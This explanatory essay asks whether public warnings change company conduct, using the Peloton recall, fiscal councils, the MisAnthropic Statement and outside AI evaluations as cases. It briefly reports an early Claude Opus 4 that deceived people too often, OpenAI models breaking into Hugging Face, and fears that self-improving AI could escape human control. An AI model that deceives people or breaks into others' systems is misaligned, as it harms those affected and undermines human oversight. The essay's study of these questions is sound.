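The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) had no penalty to announce when it warned the public about the Tread+, a treadmill that cost more than $4,000. Events moved quickly:

- **March 18, 2021:** Peloton, the maker, disclosed that a child had died in an accident with a Tread+.
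- **April 17:** The agency urged people with children to stop using the machine immediately. CPSC knew of 39 incidents, including the death, and released a video of a child being pulled under the rear roller.
- **The same day:** Peloton called the warning "inaccurate and misleading" and said there was no reason to stop using the machine, according to Southern Maryland News Net's *Peloton Recalls Tread and Tread+ Treadmills After One Child Dies*.
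- **May 5:** Peloton and the agency announced a joint recall. Peloton offered full refunds and stopped selling the Tread+, according to CPSC (2021).

The warning gave customers most of what they needed. It named one product, showed the danger and recommended a simple precaution. But as Fortune (2021) pointed out, it was not a recall, so owners who stopped using the machine could not claim a refund or repair. Some families must have been tempted to keep an expensive treadmill and watch the children more closely.

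By the time of the recall, known incidents had grown from 39 to more than 70. Some of the new reports may have come from owners who recognised their own accident in the warning, in which case the warning also produced evidence.

Peloton's chief executive apologised for having resisted at first. The company reversed its position within 18 days of the warning, which suggests that publicity mattered, because forcing a recall on an unwilling company can take years of hearings. But the warning came from an agency that Peloton knew could start those hearings, go to court and seek fines. In January 2023 Peloton agreed to pay a $19 million penalty, partly for reporting the hazard too late. It also faced lawsuits from owners.

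### Naming a product without its maker's consent

American law makes it hard for the agency to issue such a warning. Under section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, it must normally tell the maker before it publishes information that identifies a product, and allow 15 days for comments. It must also take reasonable steps to make sure the information is accurate and fair. If the agency decides to publish over the maker's objection, it must give at least five more days' notice, during which the maker can ask a court to block publication. If the agency turns out to have published something misleading, it must retract it just as prominently.

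The agency can shorten the notice if it finds that public health and safety requires it. The Peloton warning included that finding (CPSC, 2021). According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, the same section gives the agency authority to issue warnings without a company's approval.

These rules protect companies from careless accusations, but the delay also gives a company time to bargain over the wording while people keep using the product. The useful part for an AI institute is the combination of a fixed comment period, no company veto and an exception for urgent dangers. An agreement that lets a company withhold its approval indefinitely would be worse for the public than the American law that consumer groups complain about.

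The agency has since used one-sided warnings far more often. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) counted three in 2020 and 64 in 2024. ConsumerAffairs' *Product-safety warnings surged in 2024* gives two for 2020 and 39 for 2023, while Sedgwick (2025), a claims-management company, gives 26 for 2023. The sources may be counting different kinds of notice, but the first two both show a steep rise. For 2025, CPSC reports only a combined total of 542 recalls and warnings.

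The agency mostly issues warnings when it cannot get a company to recall a product, so a large number may mean that many sellers ignore it, and the rise is not evidence that warnings work well. Of the 64 warnings in 2024, 61 were for products sold online and 42 were for products from China. Peloton had a famous brand to protect, whereas an obscure online seller can disappear and return under another name. The agency has to put pressure on such sellers through the marketplaces, and in 2025 it sent more than 88,250 requests to take down listings.

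A warning also takes few resources, which helps an agency with a shrinking staff. Mondaq reports that the agency's 2026 budget request covered 459 full-time employees, down from about 545 in 2024. The agency relies heavily on companies to report their own hazards, which the law requires them to do.

### Budget watchdogs

Governments depend on voters and lenders rather than customers. About 50 countries have a fiscal council, a body of independent experts that checks the government's budget plans and says publicly if the numbers look wrong. Most fiscal councils cannot change a budget or punish anyone for a bad one, so they are better evidence about warning-only bodies than OSHA or the CPSC.

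They mainly guard against optimistic forecasts. Suppose a country's economy produces $1 trillion a year and the government collects 40% of it in taxes. If the finance minister forecasts growth of 3% instead of 2%, next year's expected output rises by $10 billion and expected revenue by $4 billion. The minister can then promise to spend that $4 billion without appearing to break a limit on the deficit.

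Debrun and Kinda (2014), in *Strengthening Post-Crisis Fiscal Credibility*, compared councils across countries for the IMF. Councils with certain features went with stronger budgets and better forecasts:

- independence from politicians in their daily work
- a duty to produce or publicly assess the budget forecasts
- a strong presence in public debate
- a formal role in monitoring the country's budget rules

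*Independent fiscal councils* (Beetsma and colleagues, 2019) used a later version of the same data and found that countries with a council had more accurate and less optimistic forecasts, and complied better with their budget rules.

But fiscal discipline may lead governments to create strong councils, rather than the other way round. A government that already intends to keep its deficit low gives up little by creating a strict council, and voters who dislike debt may demand both the council and the low deficit. A government that plans to overspend has reason to keep its council weak. Hungary's government went further in 2010, cutting off most of its council's funding and replacing its members after the council had criticised the government's plans. Such a country appears in the data with a weak council and poor discipline, although the poor discipline came first.

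The euro area partly avoids this problem because since 2013 its rules have required every member to have an independent body that monitors the budget, including countries that would never have chosen to create one. But each government still decided how much money and access to give its body, and the EU tightened its budget rules in the same years, so better compliance might have come from the new bodies or from the tighter rules.

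Britain shows how lenders use a fiscal council's work. In September 2022 the government announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without publishing a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility, which had offered to prepare one. The pound fell, the government's borrowing costs jumped, and within a month ministers had reversed most of the cuts. The missing forecast gave lenders a reason to distrust the government, because they had expected one. They were also reacting to the size of the cuts, and forced sales by pension funds made the fall in bond prices worse. When a council publishes on a known schedule, people notice if a government avoids it.

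### A warning on the eve of a share sale

On November 18, 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published the MisAnthropic Statement, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. The Center's own *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes it only as joining the coalition. The signers included the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI faster.

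They accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. The Center also criticised the company for dropping its unilateral commitments to pause and alleged that it had lobbied to weaken safety bills.

Anthropic went ahead with the share sale. On the day of the statement, it priced the shares at $83, above the advertised range of $70 to $78, according to The Munich Eye's *Anthropic Closes Up 17% on Debut After Record $81.3 Billion IPO*. The shares closed the next day at $97.17, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside the company's headquarters. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic was trying to create a "race to the top" on safety.

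Nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without the statement, and any effect on recruits, customers or legislators would take longer than a day to appear. But the statement was unlikely to deter investors. Large investors have normally placed their orders by the day a company sets its share price. The statement also told them little that was new, since Anthropic's own prospectus had warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

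The Center's main charge was that Anthropic was presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. That charge may even have attracted some buyers, since an investor who believed Anthropic would build it first had a reason to buy. The statement urged people to reject what it called a reckless attempt to amass power. It would have been easier to act on if it had named a model to withdraw or a test that Anthropic should pass before training the next one.

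Shareholders can also push a company toward less caution. Legal experts told NPR that concern for the share price could cloud decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, an average of about $44 million each, though holdings surely vary widely. That much money makes it easier for employees to resign in protest but also gives them a reason to stay quiet. On the first day of trading, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems are safe. If the company later hurries a release, critics can quote that promise to the staff and shareholders who heard it.

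### Published tests that changed an AI product

One of the clearest cases began in February 2018, when Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*. The paper tested three companies' software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph, and all three products did far worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. That August, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, adding two companies that the first study had not named, and they published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

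| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first test | Error in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named in February) | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ (named in February) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM (named in February) | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos (not named) | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon (not named) | not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies had released new versions within seven months. The companies that were not named may also have been improving, since nobody had measured them before, but their high error rates suggest that naming made a difference. The change was also easy for the named companies to accept, because customers prefer software that makes fewer mistakes.

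In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public collection of image links for training AI, pointed to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. The German nonprofit that created it took the collection offline and released a cleaned version the following August. Possessing such images is illegal, so the nonprofit faced legal pressure as well as publicity.

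Most successes of government institutes have started in private. In July 2025 the US institute, CAISI, found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and told the company, which fixed them within one business day. The public heard about it in September. Similarly, Apollo Research, a testing organisation, advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it deceived people too often. Anthropic released a later version in May 2025 and published the advice alongside it. The company said it had largely fixed the underlying problem, but its own staff had found similar faults, so Apollo's advice may not have been the reason. Both changes came before publication, so publicity itself can't have caused them, though the expectation of a public report may have added some pressure.

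*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, gives the best idea of how rare documented changes are. It covers 449 outside evaluations of leading AI models from March 2023 to August 2026. Of the 179 findings that met its criteria for a significant risk, only 25 (14%) drew a specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count, a response had to describe a particular change, such as a new safeguard, and credit the evaluation for it.

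The true rate of change could be higher, because a company may fix a fault quietly or not admit that outsiders found it. It could also be lower, because a company can credit an evaluator for a change it would have made anyway. The researchers documented some effect on policy for 40 of 211 findings, or 19%, but only one case involved binding action.

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped the release of a model that had missed its safety threshold. Researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision, but Fazl Barez of Oxford University said such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. No published outside finding appears to have caused the delay, but it followed a summer of bad publicity about OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face, which may have made the company more careful.

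Publicity can't change a company's conduct if the company controls what evaluators publish. Anthropic and OpenAI both publicly promised outside reviewers independence in September 2026. But people who spoke to Reuters said the companies were still seeking strict control over publication in private talks until at least October 5 (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it usually removes only secret details, and that reviewers can disclose large cuts.

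### What competition does to a warning

Competition can make a company ignore a warning that it would otherwise act on. Suppose a published finding would cost a company $200 million in lost customers and staff if it released a model without fixing it. Fixing the model would take two months, during which rivals would take $500 million of its sales, so the company loses less by releasing the model unfixed. If its rivals had to wait too, the delay might cost it only $50 million, and the same warning would be enough to make it fix the model. These figures are invented, but NPR reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the real situation in similar terms, as a "race dynamic in the fog of war".

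The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a cycle in which looser safety commitments speed up AI development, and the faster pace gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments further. Public criticism of one company does little to stop this cycle if its competitors aren't criticized too.

Public rankings are meant to make companies compete on safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) moved Meta from sixth place to fourth and xAI from fourth to seventh, and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Rank is a poor measure of improvement, since Meta would have gained one place just from xAI falling behind it. The same month, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that companies were weakening their commitments despite being graded on them. Mistral objected that the grading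 method penalises models that anyone can download and adapt, so customers must decide whose idea of safety to believe.

Customers could compare companies' error rates directly in the 2018 face tests, and a higher error rate meant a worse product. But a model that might help somebody build a weapon can be an excellent product for everyone who buys it, so its maker has much less to fear from a bad result. An institute could still copy the method by running the same test on every leading model, publishing all the results on one day and announcing when it will test again. A company that fixed its model could then prove it in public, and each company would know that its rivals faced the same test.
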